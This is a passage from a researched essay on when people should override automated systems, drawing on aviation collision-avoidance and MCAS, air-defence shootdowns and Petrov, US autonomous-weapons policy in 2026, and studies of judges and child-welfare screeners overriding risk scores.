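The international rules were no clearer. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, warned against such manoeuvres in a volume of mostly technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures, which pilots were more likely to use, left them free to exercise their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller had priority.

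Uneven training made the ambiguity worse. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator. The Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS, and Russia did not require the system on domestic flights. BFU listed the inconsistent rules among the causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich. Skyguide, which operated the Zurich centre, accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

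### The warning from Japan

On 31 January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided in much the same way. A Boeing 747 was climbing near the city of Yaizu towards the path of a DC-10. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that the trainee controller and the supervisor had both forgotten about the DC-10. Their conflict alert appeared only about a minute before the closest approach, because the software could not allow for the 747's turn.

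The trainee meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, but mixed up the flight numbers and told the 747 instead. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. If the trainee had used the right flight number, the human and automatic instructions would have matched. The supervisor then told flight 957 to descend, but no flight 957 was in the area.

The 747's captain heard "climb" but kept descending. He had already reduced engine power and feared that the aircraft might stall if he pulled up. He could also see the DC-10, and he assumed that the controller had considered all the traffic before issuing the instruction. These reasons were sensible, but the last was mistaken, which he could not have known from the cockpit. According to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in Eurocontrol's ACAS II Bulletin, if the 747 had followed TCAS, it would have been at about 37,800 feet at the closest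 approach, 800 feet above the DC-10's original height.

Both aircraft descended towards each other until the pilots reacted to what they saw. The 747 dived and the DC-10 pulled up, and they passed an estimated 130 feet apart. The dive injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously, and threw a drinks trolley through the cabin ceiling.

Pilots avoided this collision by sight at the last moment, but visibility was excellent, and the ACAS II Bulletin judged that they avoided it purely by chance. The investigators found that pilots at high speed and altitude cannot reliably judge another aircraft's movement until it is very close. The Überlingen collision happened at night, when both crews could see little more than lights.

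The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission recommended that ICAO tell pilots explicitly to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The commission adopted its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen.

### Putting the automatic instruction first

ICAO then changed its rules. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise, and even if they think they can see the other aircraft. They may refuse only if obeying would clearly endanger their own aircraft. A controller who hears that a crew is responding to TCAS must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. This rule for controllers already existed in 2002, but it depended on the controller hearing the crew's report.

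Engineers also changed the software to handle crews who respond the wrong way. The version in use at Überlingen could already reverse its instructions, telling the descending aircraft to climb and the climbing one to descend. But it did so only if the aircraft that had started higher was now at least 100 feet lower. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at almost the same rate, within 100 feet of each other, so they never met this condition. Eurocontrol simulated a modification that engineers had developed before the accident and found that it would have issued a reversal. The aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it. Version 7.1 of TCAS, which Europe now requires, can reverse its instructions in such cases. The change protects people from another crew's disobedience, but only if their own pilots can switch from descending to climbing within seconds.

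Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS instructions to manoeuvre, formally called resolution advisories (RAs). For *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), Eurocontrol examined radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that the study covered nine million flight hours and classed only 38 per cent of the instructions as followed. In 58 per cent of cases, the crew either did not follow the instruction or flew the opposite way. More crews were complying after 12 seconds, but almost a third of instructions were still not flown correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of controllers (IFATCA), puts the share of opposite manoeuvres at 34 per cent.

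FlightGlobal reports that pilots' compliance with simple "climb" and "descend" instructions never exceeded 30 per cent, and that reactions in the opposite direction reached 22 per cent. About half the pilots did not climb or descend fast enough, even though the study allowed a generous margin.

These numbers matter to a pilot who does obey. Suppose TCAS tells you to descend and the other crew to climb. Descending is the right choice unless they descend too, and climbing is the wrong one if they obey. Following TCAS is therefore safer as long as the other crew is more likely to obey than to do the opposite. The difference between those likelihoods looks small in the published figures, but it is probably larger in practice, because a crew that climbs too slowly counts as not complying but is still moving out of the way. Eurocontrol also acknowledges that its study is not well suited to measuring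 directly how much safety suffers.

Blajev and Drozdowski report in *TCAS RA not followed* that TCAS is estimated to cut the risk of mid-air collisions to about a fifth, even though pilots don't always comply with it. Better compliance would reduce the risk further.

One way to improve compliance is to automate the avoidance manoeuvre. An Airbus function links TCAS to the autopilot and to the display that guides the pilot's steering. *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that on the A380 and A350 this function can fly the manoeuvre without any action from the crew. Airbus introduced it partly out of fear that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. Bainbridge recommended something similar for emergencies that unfold within seconds.

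However, automatic flying may not help in every situation. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that on average pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of an instruction's duration, but complied fully in only 68 per cent of test runs. An automatic response increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced compliance in "crossing climbs", where an aircraft must climb through the other's altitude to get clear. These manoeuvres would need particular attention before an airline relied on the automatic response.

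### When the automatic system is wrong

The case for obeying TCAS depends on features that few automatic systems share. It does one job, for less than a minute at a time, using data that are seconds old. BFU argues that in that minute the pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS has. Its designers also made it stop issuing climb and descend instructions close to the ground, where they could do harm, and only warn of traffic. If a separate system warns that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, that warning takes priority. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. But researchers have years of radar data to check its performance, and nobody has a comparable record for an AI agent doing whatever its user asks.

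Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when people cannot overcome an automatic system that is wrong. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down if it appeared to be pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. Some military crews have misread correct data, but these pilots were right to resist because the data were false.

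The pilots had too little information and too little time. Before the first crash, Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual. The Lion Air crew countered it more than twenty times before losing control. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and cut power to the motor it was using, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

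Overriding MCAS could work if the crew did it early enough. The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They cut power to the motor and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. Switching off MCAS endangered nobody outside the aircraft, because no other crew was relying on it.

Boeing's redesign makes MCAS compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree. The software can now push the nose down only once for each high reading, and never so far that the pilots cannot pull it back up with the control column.

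## Air defence crews and missile warnings

Unlike the pilots of a 737 MAX, who could feel the nose dropping when MCAS went wrong, an air defence crew often has only symbols and numbers on a screen and may not discover a mistake until after it has fired. In three well-known cases, a person had to decide whether to act on a computer's output when doing so could kill people.

| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot battery, 2003 | Stanislav Petrov, 1983 |
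|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's output | An aircraft climbing and sending a civilian-type code | A missile heading for the battery | Five missiles launched from the United States |
| What was there | An Iranian airliner | A British fighter-bomber | Sunlight on clouds |
| Time to decide | Under four minutes | About one minute | About five minutes |
| Human decision | Fired | Fired | Reported a false alarm |
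| Deaths | 290 | 2 | None |

### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military jets. The Vincennes shot down the airliner seven minutes after it took off.

The ship had Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared its data tapes with what the crew had reported:

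| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, to 12,950 feet when the ship fired | Falling, to 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | Rising, to 445 knots |
| Transponder | Civilian-type code only | Also a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside its assigned airway | Veering into an attack position |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. A sailor had selected the airliner on an identification device as it took off, but the area from which the device received signals stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the airliner. That was long enough to pick up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large shared screen, where the sailor's mistake looked to everyone else like information from the computer.

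The false altitude is harder to explain. One petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his console showed it climbing. He may have confused altitude with range, or stress may have led him to see what he expected. The captain's air warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his own console but did not look at it, and the large screens could not show live altitude. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Investigators traced one of these memories to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

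The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and that intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. When one officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off until the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

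The aircraft had not answered any of the ship's radio warnings. This was weak evidence, because the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and the airline pilots were probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency. Recent experience was also misleading. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

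Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, arguing that even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have been an unidentified contact that the crew had to assume was hostile. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view fits better with Fogarty's finding that altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

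Aegis might also have shot down the airliner if it had been firing by itself. Crowe noted that it could not identify types of aircraft, and it might have had a rule to fire on unidentified aircraft approaching the ship.

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was also tracking the aircraft. Her captain correctly decided that it was no threat, and two of her crew recalled recognising it as an airliner. Their task was easier, because the aircraft was not flying towards them and they were not in a gun battle. Still, their judgement suggests that the Vincennes needed someone with time to check the altitude more than it needed fewer people.

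The rules of engagement made defending the ship the captain's primary responsibility, while a mistake would endanger the passengers. In 1987, an Iraqi missile attack on another US ship, the Stark, killed 37 sailors. As a rough calculation, if holding fire against a real attacker would lead to 37 deaths and firing on an airliner would lead to 290, firing saves lives on average only if the chance of an attack is above about 89 per cent. If a real attack would kill 290 sailors, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Rogers could not have made this calculation at the time, and did not know how many people were on board. But a rule that puts the ship first allows a captain to fire with much less certainty than a rule that counts everyone equally.

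Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone in the Navy and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. He worked for the command that ran the operation, so his conclusions about blame deserve more caution than the data from the tapes.

### Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol appeared on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They fired and hit a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men aboard.

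According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to answer an identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. Its identification equipment had probably lost power, without any warning in the cockpit.

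The crew had little information besides the software's label. Nobody had loaded their equipment with the codes for a second, unencrypted identification check that all coalition aircraft used. Their main communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked broader information about friendly flights. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software was likely to reclassify the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

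DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in perceived self-defence. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes of the accident. A human check is of little use if the correct procedure is to approve whatever the computer shows.

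Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the battery had notified a coordination centre. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the centre also classified the jet as a missile, so the second human check did not prevent the shootdown.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But crews also mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so this was only about one shootdown for every 20,000 sorties, yet it meant that two of the 11 targets they engaged were friendly. When real attacks are this rare compared with friendly flights, a crew should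 doubt an alarm even from very accurate software.

The board recommended giving operators more control, improving their displays, software and training, repairing the identification system, and improving links between units. The other changes matter at least as much as the added control, because a crew with more authority but the same information on its screen would have had no better reason not to fire on the Tornado.

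### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to assess the alarm and report to his superiors, who would tell the country's leaders if an attack was confirmed.

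After about five minutes, he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar showed no missiles, although any missiles would not yet have been within its range. Investigators eventually attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

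The story rests largely on what Petrov and a retired Soviet general, Yury Votintsev, told journalists after the cold war, so the evidence is weaker than for the two shootdowns. Petrov said he was never certain and put the odds at about fifty-fifty. He was also not the last safeguard. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch needed confirmation from several systems. That may be true, but his superiors would have had to decide within minutes, at a time of great tension, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner.

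Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not come from the computer. The satellites could report flashes that looked like launches, but the software did not assess whether a five-missile attack made sense. His reasoning could also have failed, for example if the United States had begun with a small strike on Soviet command posts.

The consequences of delay were also different. If the attack was real, a false-alarm report would have left Soviet leaders less time to retaliate, but would not have put any more Soviet cities in danger from the missiles already in flight. If the attack was not real, confirming it could have led to millions of deaths on both sides and elsewhere. For almost everyone outside the bunker, wrongly reporting a false alarm was therefore the safer mistake. Rogers and the Patriot crew, by contrast, believed they might be killed if they waited.

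### How the Army and the Navy trained their crews

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the US Army and Navy used similar technology in their Patriot and Aegis air defence systems. With either system, crews can identify each contact themselves, let the software pick out threats while a person decides whether to fire, or let the system fire automatically unless someone stops it.

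Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said training relied on rote drills and gave soldiers little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to soldiers' confidence in the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, a person had to confirm the shot and did. Kahn and colleagues see this as automation bias.

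The Navy relied more on people. Several trained sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is running automatically. A 1991 Navy manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty and told crews to send aircraft for a closer look. But it told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. A sceptical crew following that advice could still shoot down an airliner whose transponder had failed.

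The comparison shows that organisations can give crews very different jobs with the same technology, but it cannot show which approach is safer. The Army was defending against ballistic missiles while the Navy was operating among gunboats and airliners, and Kahn and colleagues do not compare accident rates. The 1991 manual also came after the Vincennes incident, so it may reflect lessons from it.

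The Vincennes is also an awkward example of too little trust in a machine. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but Crowe said that it could not identify aircraft types. Aegis recorded a climb and a civilian-type code, but the crew still had to work out what these meant. They believed one misleading device and overlooked several correct readings, so telling them to trust machines more or less would not have been enough.

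### The argument from speed

Even a well-trained crew with good displays can become too slow if enough attackers arrive at once. Suppose 30 drones approach over one minute and a person needs ten seconds to check each. One person can check six, so the defenders need five people to check them all, or one person must leave the other 24 to the software. As with the robotaxis in San Francisco, a normally harmless delay can become disastrous when many requests arrive at once.

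In US Army simulations, units lost because people kept interrupting their robots, which supports this argument. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Army ran the simulations with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, using units of a few hundred soldiers with swarms of drones and ground robots. People could review photos and video of a target before the software fired, but this slowed the unit down. A member of the programme concluded that slowing the AI to human speed would mean losing. Army researchers also thought that human interference might stop the AI from using tactics an enemy would not expect.

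The simulations are good evidence that a side can lose a battle by having humans approve every shot. But they measured who won, so they are not evidence about how many civilians or friendly soldiers each approach would kill. Human review will look like pure delay if the simulated robots rarely mistake their targets, and the published accounts do not include the rate of such mistakes.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that this reasoning is a slippery slope. He expects partial autonomy and human oversight to "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war", and militaries to go straight to full autonomy if they can. Peter Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare, cited the precedent of unrestricted submarine warfare, which the United States opposed when Germany used it in the First World War but adopted after the attack on Pearl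 Harbor.

Patriot's history supports part of Russell's concern. The Army chose an automatic default for heavy missile attacks, where the argument for it was valid, and kept it as the routine in a war with nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, when crews were far more likely to see a friendly aircraft than a missile. But such a slide is not inevitable, since the Defense Science Board responded to the accidents by recommending more human control.

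Russell suggested allowing full autonomy for a few large systems and banning it in weapons aimed at people. Defending a ship against missiles is the easiest case for automatic fire, because there is little time and an incoming missile carries nobody. However, the software has to recognise missiles reliably. A rule allowing automatic fire at missiles would also have allowed it at the Tornado and the F/A-18, because Patriot had labelled both aircraft as missiles.

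### US policy in late 2026

US policy does not require a person to approve each shot. The main rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to switch a weapon to automatic. The directive requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against very fast or numerous attacks, which is the kind of work Aegis and Patriot do.

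The 2023 wording may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memo on AI in national security dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to issue an updated directive on autonomous weapons, according to *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the memo tells the military to speed up its use of AI while ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* adds that responsibility for the use of AI stays within that chain instead of going to outside regulators. Fogarty's investigation shows the weakness of this arrangement, because the command was examining its own operation.

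The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with a proposed definition. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. They would also need adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

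The Patriot crews of 2003 could already supervise their system and stop it from firing, so these powers alone would not have saved the three airmen. The requirement for adequate monitoring data addresses what went wrong more directly, if it covers information from outside the weapon, such as the positions of friendly flights. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses. This could eventually show how often operators stop a wrongful shot, which nobody can learn from a few famous accidents. But the Pentagon office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

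The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, though a separate Senate bill would. Such a ban on launch decisions would keep a person in Petrov's position or above it, but would not guarantee that person an independent way to check a computer's warning.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and robots is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. If the number of machines grows faster than the number of supervisors, each decision will get less human attention, even if the rule on human judgement stays the same.

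## Judges and child-welfare screeners who override a risk score

The programs in this section give a judge or social worker a risk score, and nothing happens until that person decides. This makes them a poor model of an autonomous agent, but unlike the air defence cases, they provide measured data on overrides. Courts and child-welfare agencies record every decision, so researchers can estimate how often people improve on a program's advice when they override it.

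A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is, based on records about a person. For a defendant awaiting trial, the records might include age and previous arrests, and the bad outcome is a missed court date or a new arrest. For a child, the records might include the family's past contact with social services, and the outcome might be removal to foster care.

### The outcomes nobody sees

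Suppose the score recommends releasing a defendant and the judge detains him. If he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, the override was a false stop. But nobody can find out, because he is in jail and these outcomes can be observed only for defendants whom judges release.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and police rearrest 12 of them. The algorithm might have done better by releasing a different 80, but this is hard to check because some of those 80 are people the judge detained, and there is no record of how they would have behaved if released.

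The missing outcomes also make it hard for judges to learn from their mistakes. A judge may read in the newspaper about a dangerous person they released, but gets no sign when they detain someone harmless.

### Sixty-two bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there directs judges to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low, and to consider only facts that bear on those risks.

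Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for each risk. The algorithm recommended detention only for defendants with the highest score for new crimes, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges released 54 per cent of these defendants and detained 12 per cent of those the algorithm would have released. In total, they made roughly 3,200 lenient overrides and 3,800 harsh ones.

A fair comparison has to separate accuracy from leniency. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them rearrested, even if the judge is excellent at identifying who is most dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as that judge did.

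Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to estimate the missing outcomes. The judge on duty hears whatever cases come in, so judges who work comparable shifts see similar mixes of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. Those defendants' behaviour shows roughly how the whole group behaves when free, including people whom a stricter judge would have detained. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the defendants that judge released, and extended the line to where a judge would release everybody. They repeated this for a range of scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

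About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the 90 per cent figure. The journal version, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), also reports that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

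Overall, the judges seem to have detained the safer defendants, a worse result than a lottery would be expected to produce. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were rearrested, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if the court had released everybody. Since judges released 83 per cent of defendants, the people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 per cent. That figure is rough, because a small error in the 14.7 per cent estimate would change it a great deal.

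Judges may tolerate missed court dates in order to prevent violence, so Angelova and colleagues also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. By that measure, 91 per cent of judges still did worse. The extended line assumes that a pattern among the judges continues beyond the most lenient of them. When the researchers went only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst cases for everyone else, at least 87 per cent did worse.

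The objection that arrests measure police activity as well as crime is harder to answer. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, a judge who allows for this will look inaccurate. But the results were similar for violent offences alone, where police probably have less choice about whom to arrest, so uneven policing is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

### What the better judges did

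Luck alone does not explain why some judges beat the algorithm, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar risk scores. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

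Both groups treated the facts that the algorithm used, such as previous arrests, in much the same way. They differed in how they used private information, which was available to the judge but not to the algorithm. The report contained some of this information, including the defendant's address and telephone number, a description of the charge, and any warnings from the officer who had prepared the report.

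The weaker judges were harder than the better ones on people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient towards people charged with violence against an adult or flagged in the officer's warnings, although those charges and warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

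Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, release rates in unrelated cases fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The weaker judges accounted for the drop. The release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 points, while the rate for white defendants barely changed. The stricter decisions did not measurably reduce misconduct among the people released.

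These comparisons are less certain than the main result. The data were too noisy to show which individual judges were in the top tenth, so the "better" group included every judge with at least a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm. Judges in this group also ordered supervision and treatment for drug or alcohol problems more often. If those conditions helped people get to court, part of the better judges' advantage came from helping defendants rather than predicting their behavior.

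### Who bears a wrong override

A defendant wrongly held loses their freedom and perhaps a job. If the judge wrongly releases someone, the victim of the next offence suffers. Angelova and colleagues put a dollar value on both harms. At the judges' existing release rates, following the algorithm would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year and save society about $2.8 million. The court could instead release everyone and still have a lower misconduct rate than the judges had. That would free about 1,950 more people a year and be worth about $58 million in earnings and government benefits.

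The number of victims could still rise even if the rate falls. If 9 per cent of those 1,950 people missed court or committed an offence, there would be about 170 more incidents a year. At the average cost implied by the first estimate, these would cost about $1.6 million, a small fraction of what the defendants would gain. The cost estimates for crime are deliberately low, but the true costs would have to be more than 30 times as high to outweigh the gains. But the defendants would gain while other people were robbed or assaulted, and comparing dollar amounts cannot settle whether that is fair.

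Judges also have their own reasons to prefer one kind of error to the other. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice. Public scrutiny harmed defendants by making judges stricter without making them more accurate.

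A recommendation can also make it easier for judges to be lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient one raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on official advice probably has less to fear if the release goes wrong.

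### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

People did better in a study of child-abuse reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county's hotline, a screener decides whether to send a social worker to the family. In August 2016, the county began showing screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the program flagged the case, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

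A software fault then created an accidental test. Some database searches wrongly returned zero, so the program displayed scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

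The screeners often made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent a social worker in almost 60 per cent of cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30 per cent of the others. The visits suggest that they were right, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. Even when the program understated the risk of removal by more than 12 points, children who should have had a flag were as likely to be investigated as those who had one.

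The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), who extended the analysis under the same title, counted just 41 mistaken flags, so the nine-point gap could easily be chance. In their more detailed model, a mistaken flag seemed, if anything, to make an investigation more likely. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged screeners from trusting their own judgement.

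The fault was also not random. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more obvious trouble than other families with the same correct score, which would make the screeners look more perceptive than they were. But the screeners did not need to realise that a score was wrong, because they had other information. They had heard the phone call, which the program had not used, and could look up the family's records, which were still correct in the county's database. Many had also learned the job before the program existed.

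De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the program displayed only the score, not the data used to calculate it. If it had shown the false zeros, screeners might have spotted the fault, or they might have believed the zeros and not checked the records.

### A trial with hospital records

Missing outcomes are a problem in child protection too, because abuse may go unnoticed if nobody visits the family. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, largely avoided this by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anybody investigates. The study included 4,681 children in a Colorado county, and teams of social workers could see a risk score for some of them, chosen at random. The score summarised the family's history but took no account of the new allegation.

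Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm also fell, but the drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams with the score chose better which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than those passed over by teams without the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score drew the teams' attention to what had changed in a family since its earlier contact with social services.

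The trial tested whether a score helps people make decisions. It could not directly test whether people make better decisions than the algorithm would alone because, for legal and practical reasons, no group of children was assigned to the algorithm only. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have, but they calculated this rather than testing it through random assignment.

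In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in transcripts of discussions among child-welfare caseworkers. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This is probably sensible, since a mid-range score gives little reason to change one's mind.

### An experiment with nothing extra to know

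In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested what happens when people can adjust a model's prediction but have no information beyond what the model has. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American high-school pupils had scored in a maths test. Each pupil's profile listed nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background, and participants earned more for accurate predictions.

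Participants chose between a recommendation from a statistical model and one from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it. Participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they could not adjust the recommendation, and being able to adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points.

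The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points (p = 0.04). Yet the participants who could make adjustments were more confident in their answers.

The participants also handled large errors worse than small ones. When a recommendation was at least 26 points off, they changed it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for smaller errors, and their changes were smaller too. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed as an emergency brake. But a large error in this task probably meant that a pupil had done much better or worse than the profile suggested, and participants could not tell from the screen when that had happened.

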